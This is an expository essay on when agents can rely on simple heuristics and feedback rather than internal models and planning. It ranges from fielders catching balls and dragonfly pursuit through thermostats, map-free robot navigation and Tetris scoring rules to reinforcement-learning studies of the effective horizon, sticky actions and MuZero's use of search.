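Most AI developers do not penalize their networks for description length, so it matters whether heuristics appear without that penalty. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, with no complexity limit. A language model wrote the training tasks, about 7,000 for each of the three environments, to resemble everyday problems.

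On Binz and colleagues' test problems, the average Gini coefficient of the transformers' weights was 0.34 when the order of importance was known, 0.07 when the directions were known and 0.18 when neither was. The first figure seems too low for one-reason decision-making, which is how Jagadish and colleagues describe it. With four cues, relying entirely on one gives 0.75. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give 0.38, and weights drawn from a bell curve, like those in the test problems, average about 0.3, so a transformer that used exactly the right weights would have scored about the same. The result for known directions is more convincing, because the transformers' weights were much more equal than the right ones.

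Ordinary training may itself create some preference for simplicity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studied transformers that could either memorise their training tasks or learn the general pattern behind them. A trade-off between accuracy and complexity almost perfectly predicted which strategy they would use at each stage of training. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) found that transformers preferred the simpler explanation when a simple and a complex one both fitted the examples. However, a heuristic in the sense used here ignores some of the evidence, so choosing the simplest explanation that fits all of it does not count as one.

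Large language models seem to give some cues more weight than others when they make choices of this kind, rather than just counting them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) tried to predict which of two options a model would pick in questions about drugs, policies and software. Counting the cues in favour of each option predicted 63 per cent of the choices, adding up the differences between the options with equal weights predicted 69 per cent, and a statistical model fitted to the language model's earlier choices predicted 80 per cent. The comparison did not include a one-cue rule, so we can't tell from these figures how often a single cue decided the choice.

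## Controlling by feedback without predicting

An agent that uses the rules for comparing cities or houses makes one judgement, and nothing corrects it if it is wrong. Under *feedback* control, an agent repeatedly measures how far things are from where they should be and acts to reduce the difference, so it can start badly and improve. It may not need to predict what will happen next, because it will soon observe it.

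### Running to catch a ball

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a fielder can catch a ball by attending to a single angle and ignoring the ball's speed, its spin, the wind and everything else that determines its path. They are responding to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote that someone catching a ball behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations".

To see how, leave out air resistance and suppose that the ball starts at the height of the fielder's eyes, with upward speed *u* and horizontal speed *v*. After *t* seconds its height above eye level is $y = ut - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It returns to eye level after $T = 2u/g$ seconds, so we can replace *u* with *gT*/2 and write the height as $y = \tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)$. For a fielder standing at the landing point, the ball's horizontal distance is what it still has to travel, $x =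 v(T-t)$. The tangent of the elevation angle α, between the horizontal and the line of sight to the ball, is the height divided by the distance:

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{y}{x} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)}{v(T-t)} = \frac{gt}{2v}.$$

The remaining time cancels, so the tangent rises at a constant rate until the catch. Open Book Publishers' *Problem 58*, a worked exercise, shows that the rate is also constant for a fielder who runs towards the ball at a steady speed and arrives just in time.

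A fielder in the wrong place sees a different pattern. This table gives the tangent for a ball that travels 45 metres in three seconds.

| Seconds | Ball will land 5 m in front | Ball will land at the fielder | Ball will land 5 m behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 2.45 |

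In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman proposed that a fielder can catch a fly ball by adjusting their running speed until the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises steadily. If the rise slows down, the fielder should run forward, and if it speeds up, the fielder should run back.

The rule still works with air resistance, which can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, gave a more general reason why. The fielder's distance from the ball is always $x = y/\tan\alpha$. If the tangent has been rising steadily, it is still positive and finite when the ball comes down to eye level. At that moment *y* is zero, so *x* must be zero too, and the ball has reached the fielder. This argument doesn't depend on gravity or the shape of the path. Any steady rate of increase works, so the fielder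 doesn't need to know a particular one in advance.

The rule works only if the fielder runs fast enough and the ball keeps moving towards the fielder. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) models high, spinning balls that break the second condition because their paths loop near the top, briefly carrying them backwards.

The best-known version, the *gaze heuristic*, is the even simpler rule of keeping the angle itself constant. Gigerenzer and Brighton recommend it only once the ball is high in the air. McLeod and Dienes explain that while the ball is still climbing, a fielder can stop the angle from growing only by backing away, even if the ball is going to land in front.

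### What fielders and dogs do

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled fielders while a machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each of them, varying the speed so that the balls fell up to about ten metres in front of or behind them. The fielders accelerated and slowed down differently for different distances, but the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation rose at a nearly constant rate. Only three of a sample of 42 catches showed a reliable departure from a constant rate.

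Fielders with more than a metre or two to cover were still moving when the ball arrived. When the machine fired at a steeper angle, the ball took four seconds instead of three to land in much the same place, and a fielder ran more slowly, again arriving at the same moment as the ball. A fielder who knew the landing point could have gone there early and waited. McLeod and Dienes took this timing as a sign that the fielders didn't know the landing point, though they accepted that fielders might have known it and not used it.

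Ordinary catches can't show whether fielders predict a ball's path or follow Chapman's rule, because accurate prediction leads to similar running paths. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had 12 college baseball and softball players chase virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. According to Brown University (2010), where the experiment took place, the players kept adjusting to the ball as Chapman's rule requires, and their movements fitted that rule better than a mental model of the ball's trajectory.

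They also fitted better than a rival feedback rule, in which the runner keeps the ball's image moving in a straight line. However, *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* found that pattern in two dogs wearing head cameras. When a Frisbee swerved, the dog kept the image on its line for as long as it could, then started a new one. Two dogs are a small sample, but the result is informative because no dog could have predicted the swerves from the throw.

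A more recent experiment favours prediction. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) analysed 11 volunteers who chased virtual balls under normal gravity and under gravity 10 per cent weaker or stronger. Chapman's rule requires no value for gravity, but a fielder who estimates the remaining flight time must assume one. The volunteers' paths changed with gravity much as implied by a predictive model that gave Earth's gravity a weight of 19 per cent and the simulated gravity 81 per cent. A controller based on the feedback rule did not reproduce these changes, even with extra adjustable parameters. The two models were almost indistinguishable under normal gravity, so the result is compatible with Fink's.

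This is good evidence that people use some knowledge of gravity when they run, but it comes from easy catches, in which every ball landed three metres from where the volunteer started. The predictive model is also itself a feedback controller. It re-estimates the landing point from the current view throughout the flight, rather than calculating it once at the start, so new observations can correct a wrong assumption.

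### When prediction takes over

An agent can follow the running rule's path without using the rule. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a catcher that kept a probability distribution over the ball's position and velocity and predicted its flight with an internal model, neither of which the rule requires. The catcher chose the movements with the lowest expected penalty for its final distance from the ball, its uncertainty and its effort. After each step it looked again and replanned.

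Belousov and colleagues gave their optimal-control catcher a ball that flew 15 metres in three seconds and landed about six metres from where the catcher started. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, as Chapman's rule requires, and the catcher's movements also fitted three other catching heuristics from the literature. They conclude that these apparent rules of thumb are solutions to an optimal control problem. That is true of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that human fielders solve the problem. A fielder using only Chapman's rule would run in much the same way, and would lose little by having no model.

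When the ball was going too far over its head to reach by running backwards, the catcher turned away, sprinted, and turned round again near the landing point. None of the four heuristics describes this run. The catcher couldn't see the ball while its back was turned, so it had to rely on its prediction.

Belousov and colleagues then varied the unpredictability of the ball's flight relative to the error in seeing the ball, and the catcher's reaction time relative to the duration of the flight. When reactions were slow but the flight was predictable, the catcher ran straight to the expected landing point. When the flight was less predictable, it turned to look at the ball several times on the way. When reactions were slow and the flight was very unpredictable, it missed. A baseball outfielder has about three seconds to catch the ball and reacts in about a fifth of a second, so there is time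 to use feedback. The player crouching behind the batter has only a fraction of a second to catch a pitch.

Whether an agent should predict also depends on its objective. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best policy for pursuing a target that moves at constant velocity and is therefore easy to predict. If the reward doesn't depend on how close the pursuer is along the way, the best policy is mostly to head for where the target will be. But chasing the target's current position can be better when the reward depends on staying close throughout.

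### Internal models in a dragonfly

Dragonflies catch 83 to 97 per cent of the prey they pursue, according to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*. Several guidance rules could explain their flight paths, so Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues also tracked the orientation of the head and body. Turning the body should sweep the prey's image across the dragonfly's eye, but they found that the head made predictive rotations that kept the prey in view. These rotations require information about how the dragonfly's own body moves and where the prey is going. The dragonflies used vision mainly to react to unexpected movements by the prey. HHMI (2014), the medical institute that runs their laboratory, described this as combining prediction and reaction.

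The dragonfly nevertheless controls simple quantities. *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception* (Lin and Leonardo, 2017) reports that it keeps the prey directly overhead, aligns its body with the prey's direction of flight, and centres its gaze on the prey. If the prey swerves, the dragonfly manoeuvres to restore all three. So an animal can use an internal model to help hold a heuristic's variables steady.

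Other insects may intercept prey without predicting its path. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species*, found that *proportional navigation* explained the attacks of robber flies and killer flies. Under this rule, the pursuer's turning rate is proportional to how fast its line of sight to the target rotates. If that line stops rotating while the distance shrinks, the two are on course to collide.

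### A thermostat that stores the disturbance

A feedback controller may still need to contain information about its environment. For example, if each kilowatt of heating keeps a room five degrees warmer than the air outdoors, a heating system needs three kilowatts to keep the room at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside.

A *proportional* controller supplies heat in proportion to the present shortfall, say one kilowatt for each degree. The room then settles at 17.5 °C, where a shortfall of 2.5 degrees produces 2.5 kilowatts. It can't settle at 20 °C, because the controller would supply no heat at that temperature. Supplying ten kilowatts per degree brings the room to 19.7 °C but doesn't remove the shortfall.

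An *integral* controller adds up the shortfall over time:

$$u(t) = k\int_0^t \bigl(20 - \theta(s)\bigr)\,ds,$$

where *u* is now the heating power, θ the room temperature and *k* a constant that sets how fast the power changes. The power rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm. It can remain constant only if the room is at exactly 20 °C.

| Outdoors | Room under proportional control | Room under integral control | Power stored by the integral controller |
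|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 17.5 °C | 20 °C | 3 kW |
| 0 °C | 16.7 °C | 20 °C | 4 kW |
| −5 °C | 15.8 °C | 20 °C | 5 kW |

Anyone who knew the house could work out the outdoor temperature from the last column, even though the integral controller has no outdoor thermometer. But the stored number measures only the total effect of whatever is cooling the room, so a draughty window could produce the same number as a cold night.

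### The internal model principle

An integrator, which adds up the error over time, can cancel a constant disturbance because it can hold a constant value by itself. In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more general result for linear systems, the *internal model principle*. If a controller removes the error completely, and still does so when certain properties of the system change slightly, it must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance or the signal it has to follow.

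*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) extends the argument to a much wider class of systems. While control is perfect, the error is zero, so the controller receives no new information from outside and its next action can depend only on its own state. If the disturbance is changing, the controller can keep matching it only if its internal state changes in step with the process outside.

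| Disturbance *d* | Process that generates it | What the controller must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant cold | $\dot d = 0$ | One integrator |
| Steady cooling | $\ddot d = 0$ | Two integrators in series |
| Regular swing | $\ddot d = -\omega^2 d$ | An oscillator of the same frequency |

Here $\dot d$ is the rate at which the disturbance changes, $\ddot d$ is the rate at which that rate changes, and ω sets the frequency of the swing. Suppose the outdoor temperature falls by one degree an hour, so the heating must rise by 0.2 kilowatts an hour. If the thermostat has one integrator and adds 0.4 kilowatts an hour for each degree of shortfall, the room stays half a degree too cold for as long as the cooling lasts. A second integrator can adjust to the rate of cooling and remove the error.

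This copy is a working part of the controller, unlike the beliefs that an observer could attribute to a doorstop, but it may be very small. *The Internal Model Principle*, which explains Wonham's general version of the theorem, points out that the theorem counts two states of the environment as different only if they eventually make the controller behave differently. For constant cold, the whole model is one stored number. The thermostat doesn't use this model to plan, because it never compares possible actions.

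The principle also applies only to perfect control. The strong proportional controller came within a third of a degree of the target without an integrator, and many tasks tolerate such errors. McLeod and Dienes estimate that a fielder who stretches or lunges can catch a ball from almost two metres away. Wonham notes that feedback alone can make the error small, but the controller must react very strongly to it.

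### The world as its own best model

Wonham compares the principle to advice that Mark Twain received as an apprentice river pilot, which was to steer by the remembered shape of the river and "never mind the one that's before your eyes". Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model, wanted his robots to act on what they currently sensed instead. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that explicit models get in the way of simple kinds of intelligence. A robot has to build its model from what it senses, and the model becomes outdated when somebody moves a chair. Sensing the room again is easy and shows where the chair is now.

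Brooks built robots with layers of control, each connecting sensors to actions. In one robot, the lowest layer steered it away from nearby objects, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. One part of its control system drove it until a can was in front of its arm, but sent the arm no message. The arm began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped, so the robot's position replaced a stored record that a can was within reach.

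These robots showed that the approach could work in an ordinary office. Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov proved in 1987 that a robot without a map can be certain of finding its way. Their robot is a point on a plane with obstacles of any shape. It knows its own position and the target's, but it detects an obstacle only by touching it. The method, *Bug1*, has three steps:

1. Move straight towards the target until you reach it or hit an obstacle.
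2. Follow the obstacle's edge all the way round, remembering the point on it closest to the target.
3. Return to that point by the shorter way along the edge, then go back to step 1.

The robot leaves each obstacle from the obstacle's closest point to the target and then moves closer still. It can therefore never meet the same obstacle again, so it can't circle forever, as a simple wall-follower can. If the straight line from the closest point to the target leads directly into the obstacle, the target is unreachable and the robot can stop.

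The same reasoning limits the length of the journey. Going round an obstacle once covers its perimeter, and returning to the closest point adds at most half as much again. The straight stretches add up to no more than the original distance to the target, because the robot always leaves an obstacle at least as close to the target as it was on arrival. If *D* is that distance and $p_i$ are the perimeters of the obstacles it meets, the path length *L* satisfies

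$$L \le D + 1.5\sum_i p_i.$$

If the target is 100 metres away and two obstacles have perimeters of 40 and 60 metres, the robot travels at most 250 metres. Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that no method restricted to the same information can guarantee a path much shorter than $D + \sum_i p_i$, which is 200 metres here.

The robot does need some memory. It stores the closest point found so far and the distances it uses to work out which way back is shorter. It discards these when it leaves the obstacle, so Bug1 makes the full circuit of the same obstacles on every journey. A robot with a map could go round each obstacle by the shorter side and would never need more than 150 metres. A map is therefore worth having if the robot will use the same area often and the obstacles stay where they are.

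### What breaks feedback

Delay makes a controller react to errors that it may already have corrected. Suppose water takes ten seconds to travel from a shower's tap to its head, and the bather turns the tap once a second to correct a fixed share of the temperature error. If that share is more than about 15 per cent, the swings between hot and cold grow. Without the delay, the bather could safely correct the whole error in one step. A bather who keeps track of the corrections still in the pipe can react more strongly, but this requires a small model of the pipe. The engineer Otto Smith designed controllers on this principle in the 1950s. People also seem to compensate for their own delays, since *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* found that human pursuers sometimes change direction before their target does.

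Feedback can cope with a hidden state if the state's effects reach the sensors in time. A thermostat can't sense the outdoor temperature, but it can sense the resulting change in the room. A ball behind a sprinting fielder's back gives no such signal. Aguado and López-Moliner hid the ball for the last tenth of its flight and asked volunteers to press a button when they thought it was back at eye level. The volunteers relied more on what they already knew when they couldn't see the ball: their timing errors fitted a weight of about 50 per cent on Earth's gravity, compared with 19 per cent while they were running.

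Some errors can't be corrected once they are detected. McLeod and Dienes describe a fielder who set off too slowly for a ball going over his head. The tangent of his gaze angle kept accelerating and he kept running faster, as the rule requires, but the ball passed just out of reach. The rule controls how a fielder runs but doesn't determine whether a catch is possible. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people don't use the rule to judge whether they can catch a ball. A robot that detects a staircase only by falling down it has a worse version of the same problem. It needs either to predict the fall or to have a sensor that detects the edge early enough for ordinary feedback to prevent it.

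Feedback control also needs frequent signals that show which way to correct. A fielder can see the ball's angle change throughout its flight, and Bug1 can calculate its distance from the target at every step. A robot that didn't know the target's position and received a signal only on arrival would have no measurements to compare along the way, so it would have to search the plane.

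## Sequential tasks in which looking ahead adds little

In some long tasks, an agent can do well by judging only the immediate result of each move, and in a few it can follow a fixed list of moves without observing anything. In many games and errands, though, feedback is little help because a move may help or cause trouble a hundred moves later. The obvious remedy is to try out sequences of moves in a model before making the first one.

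### Tetris without forecasts

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a grid ten squares wide and twenty high. The player turns each piece and chooses where it lands. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when the next piece has no room. Tetris has about 7 × 2²⁰⁰ states. Algorta and Şimşek (2019) point out in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* that there is no known method for quickly working out how to clear the most rows, even when the player knows the whole sequence of pieces in advance.

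Most of the successful programs they review do not plan beyond the current piece. They give each possible placement a score and choose the highest. Pierre Dellacherie, who called himself an average player, tuned this rule by hand:

$$\text{score} = -4\,(\text{holes}) - \text{wells} - \text{row transitions} - \text{column transitions} - \text{landing height} + \text{eroded cells}.$$

A hole is an empty square with a full one above it, and a well is a narrow vertical gap. Transitions are changes between full and empty squares along a row or column, and the last term rewards pieces that complete rows. This rule cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game. Computer-tuned rules with a few more features later cleared 35 million and 51 million. Each row takes two and a half pieces, so a program that clears 35 million rows makes almost 90 million placements before it loses.

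Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016) asked in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* how much of such a rule a player needs to know. Using the scoring function of BCTS, one of the programs that reached 35 million, they looked for the dominance relations that Şimşek had found in tables of data. For example, if holes matter more than height, a placement that leaves one fewer hole than another but lands one row higher cumulatively dominates it.

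The median number of possible placements is 17. Removing those ruled out by simple dominance reduces the median to 3, and using cumulative dominance reduces it to 1. In at least half of all decisions, a player who knew only the order and direction of the features would have just one candidate left.

For each placement, the player must still know where the piece will come to rest, which rows will vanish and how many holes will remain. This knowledge is a model used for planning, although it covers only one step and follows exactly from the rules of the game. The player doesn't need to predict which pieces will come next or where they will go.

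The features also help explain why looking ahead adds little. A hole does its harm later, because the player can't complete its row until the rows above have gone. Penalising holes therefore already takes later moves into account, much as Simon's house seller did in setting an acceptable price. In the referees' reports released by ICML, the conference that published the study, one referee worried that the study's lesson was merely that good features make sequential decisions easy. That is a fair description of the result, since people had already found the features that matter, as they had with the tables of data.

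In Tetris, choosing where to place a piece seems to be easier than predicting the rest of the game. *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* observed that methods estimating the future score from each position had done poorly, while methods that searched directly for a good policy had done best. It conjectured that good policies for Tetris are simpler to represent than the values of its positions.

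Looking further ahead may still help. A 2005 program that used the next piece as well as the current one cleared 480 million rows, although Algorta and Şimşek don't consider its score comparable with the others. They also doubt that a weighted sum is the best choice under scoring systems that give a large bonus for clearing four rows at once. To earn that bonus, a player has to leave a deep gap and wait for a long piece to fill it.

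### Judging a move by playing at random afterwards

An agent without expert features needs another way to estimate a move's long-term value. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied a crude one in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. The agent tries a move, acts at random until the task ends, and records the total reward. It does this several times for each possible move, commits to the move with the highest average, and repeats the procedure at the next step.

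Suppose a robot chooses between two doors, each leading to a junction with two rooms. The rooms behind the left door contain rewards of 10 and 0, and those behind the right door contain 4 each. Choosing rooms at random would earn 5 on average behind the left door and 4 behind the right, so the robot goes left. At the junction it compares 10 with 0 and takes the 10. The robot earned twice the estimated 5, but by using that estimate it still ranked the doors correctly.

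If the rooms on the right contain 6 each, the average is 5 on the left and 6 on the right, and with enough trials the robot will choose the wrong door. It can avoid this by trying every *pair* of moves before acting at random, because the best pair on the left earns 10. In general, the agent can try every sequence of *k* moves, follow each with *m* random trials, and take the first move of the best sequence.

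The *effective horizon* combines the two costs. If *A* is the number of actions, and $m_k$ is the smallest number of trials that gives the method at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, then

$$H_k = k + \log_A m_k, \qquad H = \min_k H_k.$$

For a task of $T$ steps, the method needs $T^2A^H$ steps of experience, where $A$ is the number of actions available at each step and $H$ is the effective horizon. The effective horizon therefore determines how quickly the task gets harder as the number of actions grows, and it can be much smaller than $T$.

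In a hypothetical corridor with ten junctions, a robot must choose between two doors at each junction. One door leads onwards, and the other leads to a dead end where the robot can earn nothing more.

| When the robot earns a reward | Trials needed per action | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each correct door, paid at once | 1 | 1 |
| The same points, paid at the end | 1 | 1 |
| One point, only for ten correct doors | about 240 | about 9 |

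In the first two cases, a trial that begins with the correct door always earns at least one point, and one that begins with the wrong door earns nothing. Delaying the reward makes no difference because the robot only compares totals. In the third case, a trial that starts correctly has only a 1 in 512 chance of finding the reward, and the robot would do better to try all 1,024 routes one by one. A task is hard for this method when random behaviour almost never earns a reward that distinguishes a good move from a bad one, but a long delay before the reward need not make it hard.

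Laidlaw and colleagues examined 155 tasks from standard benchmarks: 67 based on Atari video games, 55 on Procgen, a collection of computer-generated games, and 33 on small grid worlds. They listed every state in each task, sometimes tens of millions, and calculated the exact value of every action under random play. They also trained agents with PPO, a widely used model-free method that uses neural networks.

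| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action under random play is optimal | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| It is not optimal | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

One step of comparison was enough in 104 of the 155 tasks, and in 80 of the 95 that PPO solved. Most of the others needed only a few more steps. Laidlaw and colleagues then used the effective horizon to predict how much experience PPO would need. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual amounts, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the tasks. Predictions from a standard worst-case bound had a correlation of only 0.24. For DQN, another model-free method, predictions from the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.74.

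The effective horizon also predicted whether each method would succeed at all within five million steps, with 86 per cent accuracy for both. Always predicting success would have been right 61 per cent of the time for PPO and 75 per cent for DQN, so the improvement is large for PPO but modest for DQN. Both accuracy figures use the cut-off between predicted success and failure that worked best on these same tasks.

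These results explain much of why simple training works on popular benchmarks. They are less useful for predicting how it will do on a new task, because calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of the environment. The tasks were also short (10 to 200 steps) and deterministic, so the same actions always had the same results.

### Fixed lists of moves

Determinism makes a task easier regardless of how good the agent is. If a task always starts in the same state and has no chance events, some fixed list of actions is an optimal policy, and the agent can carry it out without observing anything.

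Looking ahead added little in nearly all Atari games, which were one of the main tests of reinforcement learning in the 2010s. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, a program that stores the sequences of moves it has tried and repeats the best one, with occasional random changes. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. During training it builds a kind of model, a tree recording what followed each sequence of moves. But the tree covers only situations the Brute has already met, and the resulting policy is a fixed list of moves.

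The paper introduced *sticky actions* to make such lists fail. At each step there is a 25 per cent chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of performing the new one. A list of twenty moves, each different from the one before, has about a 0.3 per cent chance of running as written. The table gives average scores without and with sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
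|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN chooses each move from what is on the screen, so it can recover from an unwanted repetition. The Brute can't, because it only replays memorised moves. Without the random repetitions, though, it scored higher than DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, so a comparison based on those scores would have favoured it. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software package for this kind of research, made these repetitions, known as sticky actions, the default setting. It reports that they usually lowered the scores of DQN and a stronger relative, Rainbow, but that both could still learn.

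In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also used sticky actions to test the effective horizon, adding them to the same 155 tasks. In more than half, choosing the action that would score best if all later moves were random still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best possible result. They also built SQIRL, a learning method that explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It found an optimal policy in 85 per cent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed. Unlike memorised lists of actions, shallow methods therefore don't depend on determinism to succeed on these benchmarks.

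### Walking in simulation

Walking looks as if it should need more than this, since a walker has to coordinate many joints and keep its balance. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained simulated bodies to move using a policy with no neural network, memory or prediction. The policy multiplies the current measurements *x* by a table of fixed numbers *M* to get the commands to the joints:

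$$\text{action} = Mx.$$

To improve *M*, they changed all its entries by small random amounts, ran the body once with the changes added and once with them subtracted, and moved *M* towards whichever version earned more reward. They averaged over many such pairs at each step and added refinements, such as putting the measurements on a common scale.

On the hardest task, a humanoid, the method found policies with average rewards above 11,500, the highest anyone had reported. The humanoid could get about 5,000 by standing still, so this score required movement. On a running task called HalfCheetah, the linear policy scored only about 5,000, while SAC, a method that uses neural networks, scored about 11,500. In training runs with 100 different random starting points, the linear method succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most tasks but only 20 per cent on one two-legged walker.

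A linear policy still responds to the body's state. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed even that. In their *open-loop* controller, each joint follows a wave that depends only on time:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i.$$

Here $q_i$ is the desired position of joint *i*, $a_i$ and $b_i$ set the size and centre of its swing, $\varphi_i$ sets its timing relative to the other joints, and $\theta_i$ advances at one speed in the first half of the cycle and another in the second. This controller had 800 times fewer parameters than PPO and did about as well on five simulated tasks, though it did not match SAC. A simple feedback loop at each joint turned the desired position into a force, but nothing in the controller measured whether the body was upright or moving forward.

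Raffin and colleagues then moved policies from simulation to a real four-legged robot the size of a cat. SAC's policy slowed from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot because it had learned rapid, jerky commands that the real motors couldn't follow. The open-loop controller slowed from 0.55 to 0.36. The researchers had deliberately left out the random variation that engineers often add to training to aid this transfer, so the comparison doesn't show how SAC would do at its best.

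The open-loop controller succeeds because walking on level ground is repetitive and the body's mechanics absorb small errors. It performed worse when something pushed the body, because it could not sense the push. Touchette and Lloyd's blind term, the control achievable without sensing, is evidently large here, so a good walking score on these benchmarks is weak evidence about what an agent knows.

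### How much experience a model saves

The best argument for learning a model is that it makes better use of experience, since what a robot learns about the doors around it can help it reach any destination. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that model-based methods perform better when real experience is scarce or expensive.

In small environments, where an agent can keep a separate entry for every state, the theoretical advantage of having a model is limited. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) compares how much data methods need to find a nearly optimal policy. The minimum for any method grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, where γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. Plain Q-learning, the classic model-free method, can need an amount proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, a difference of roughly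 a factor of 100 when γ is 0.99. However, reducing the variance of Q-learning's estimates can close the gap without a model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that model-based methods often need the least data possible but use more memory and computation.

The gap can be far larger when there are too many states to list. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied environments with many variables, each depending on only a few others. A building with 30 switches has about a billion possible states, but if each switch affects only its neighbour, a short list of rules describes the whole building. The value of a state may have no such short description, because it can depend on all the switches together.

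Sun and colleagues proved that there are families of such environments, with tasks of *H* steps, in which the experience a model-based method needs grows only as a power of *H*, while every model-free method of a certain kind needs on the order of $2^H$ attempts, or about a billion for 30 steps. With substantially fewer attempts, there is some environment in the family where the model-free method has at least a one-in-three chance of ending up with a policy that falls short of the best possible by half the maximum reward.

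The proof assumes that the model-based learner starts with a list of candidate models that includes the true one, while the model-free learner starts with the optimal policies and values for those models and can observe the world only through them. For example, the model-free learner might learn that every candidate policy would turn left here, but not which switches are on. Sun and colleagues note that a richer set of candidate values could reveal the state and remove the gap between the two learners. The theorem is strong evidence that models can be enormously useful where the environment has simple rules with complicated consequences, but it doesn't rule out every model-free method there.

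Model-based and model-free methods still compete in practice. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) acknowledges that two model-based systems, DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2, achieve strong results from limited experience. But it aims to improve a model-free method, because models take extra computation and memory to learn and use, and their errors limit the value of simulated experience.

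### When planning helps

A model can be valuable during training even if the finished agent hardly uses it. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model and uses it to search through possible futures before acting. MuZero's search produces better targets for the policy network to imitate, chooses the moves from which the system gathers experience, and chooses moves after training. They switched these three uses on and off in eight tasks, including Atari games, control of simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board.

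| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score (full MuZero = 100) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| Only to produce learning targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7 |
| Both, but not after training | 90.3 |
| Both, and after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. After training, the policy network alone kept about nine-tenths of the score in the median task, and search was crucial only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still learned good policies in most tasks and reasonable ones even in Sokoban and Go.

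These figures come from agents that had ample experience and were tested on the tasks they had trained for, so they don't measure how much planning reduces the experience an agent needs. Planning ought to help more in unfamiliar situations, and Hamrick and colleagues tested this with new mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and searching with the game's own simulator, a perfect model, helped more. Even with the simulator, the agents did much worse than agents trained on those mazes. The search relied on learned estimates of which moves were promising and how good each position was, and those estimates were wrong in the new mazes.

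Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* why even a perfect model may be of little use. Their example resembles the corridor with a reward only for a perfect run, but with ten actions at each step. An agent that imagines 1,000 random plans has a 63 per cent chance of including the right one if the plans are three steps long, but a one in ten million chance if they are ten steps long. An agent that knew the true value of each position could simply choose the best next action every time.

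They then compared two leading methods with similar designs. TD-MPC2 searches with a learned model before it acts. MR.Q also learns to predict the effects of its actions, but it uses these predictions only to form a better state representation and acts without searching. Their learned models were about equally accurate. Yet searching improved TD-MPC2's results on nearly all the simulated control tasks tested, while adding the same search to MR.Q consistently made its results worse.

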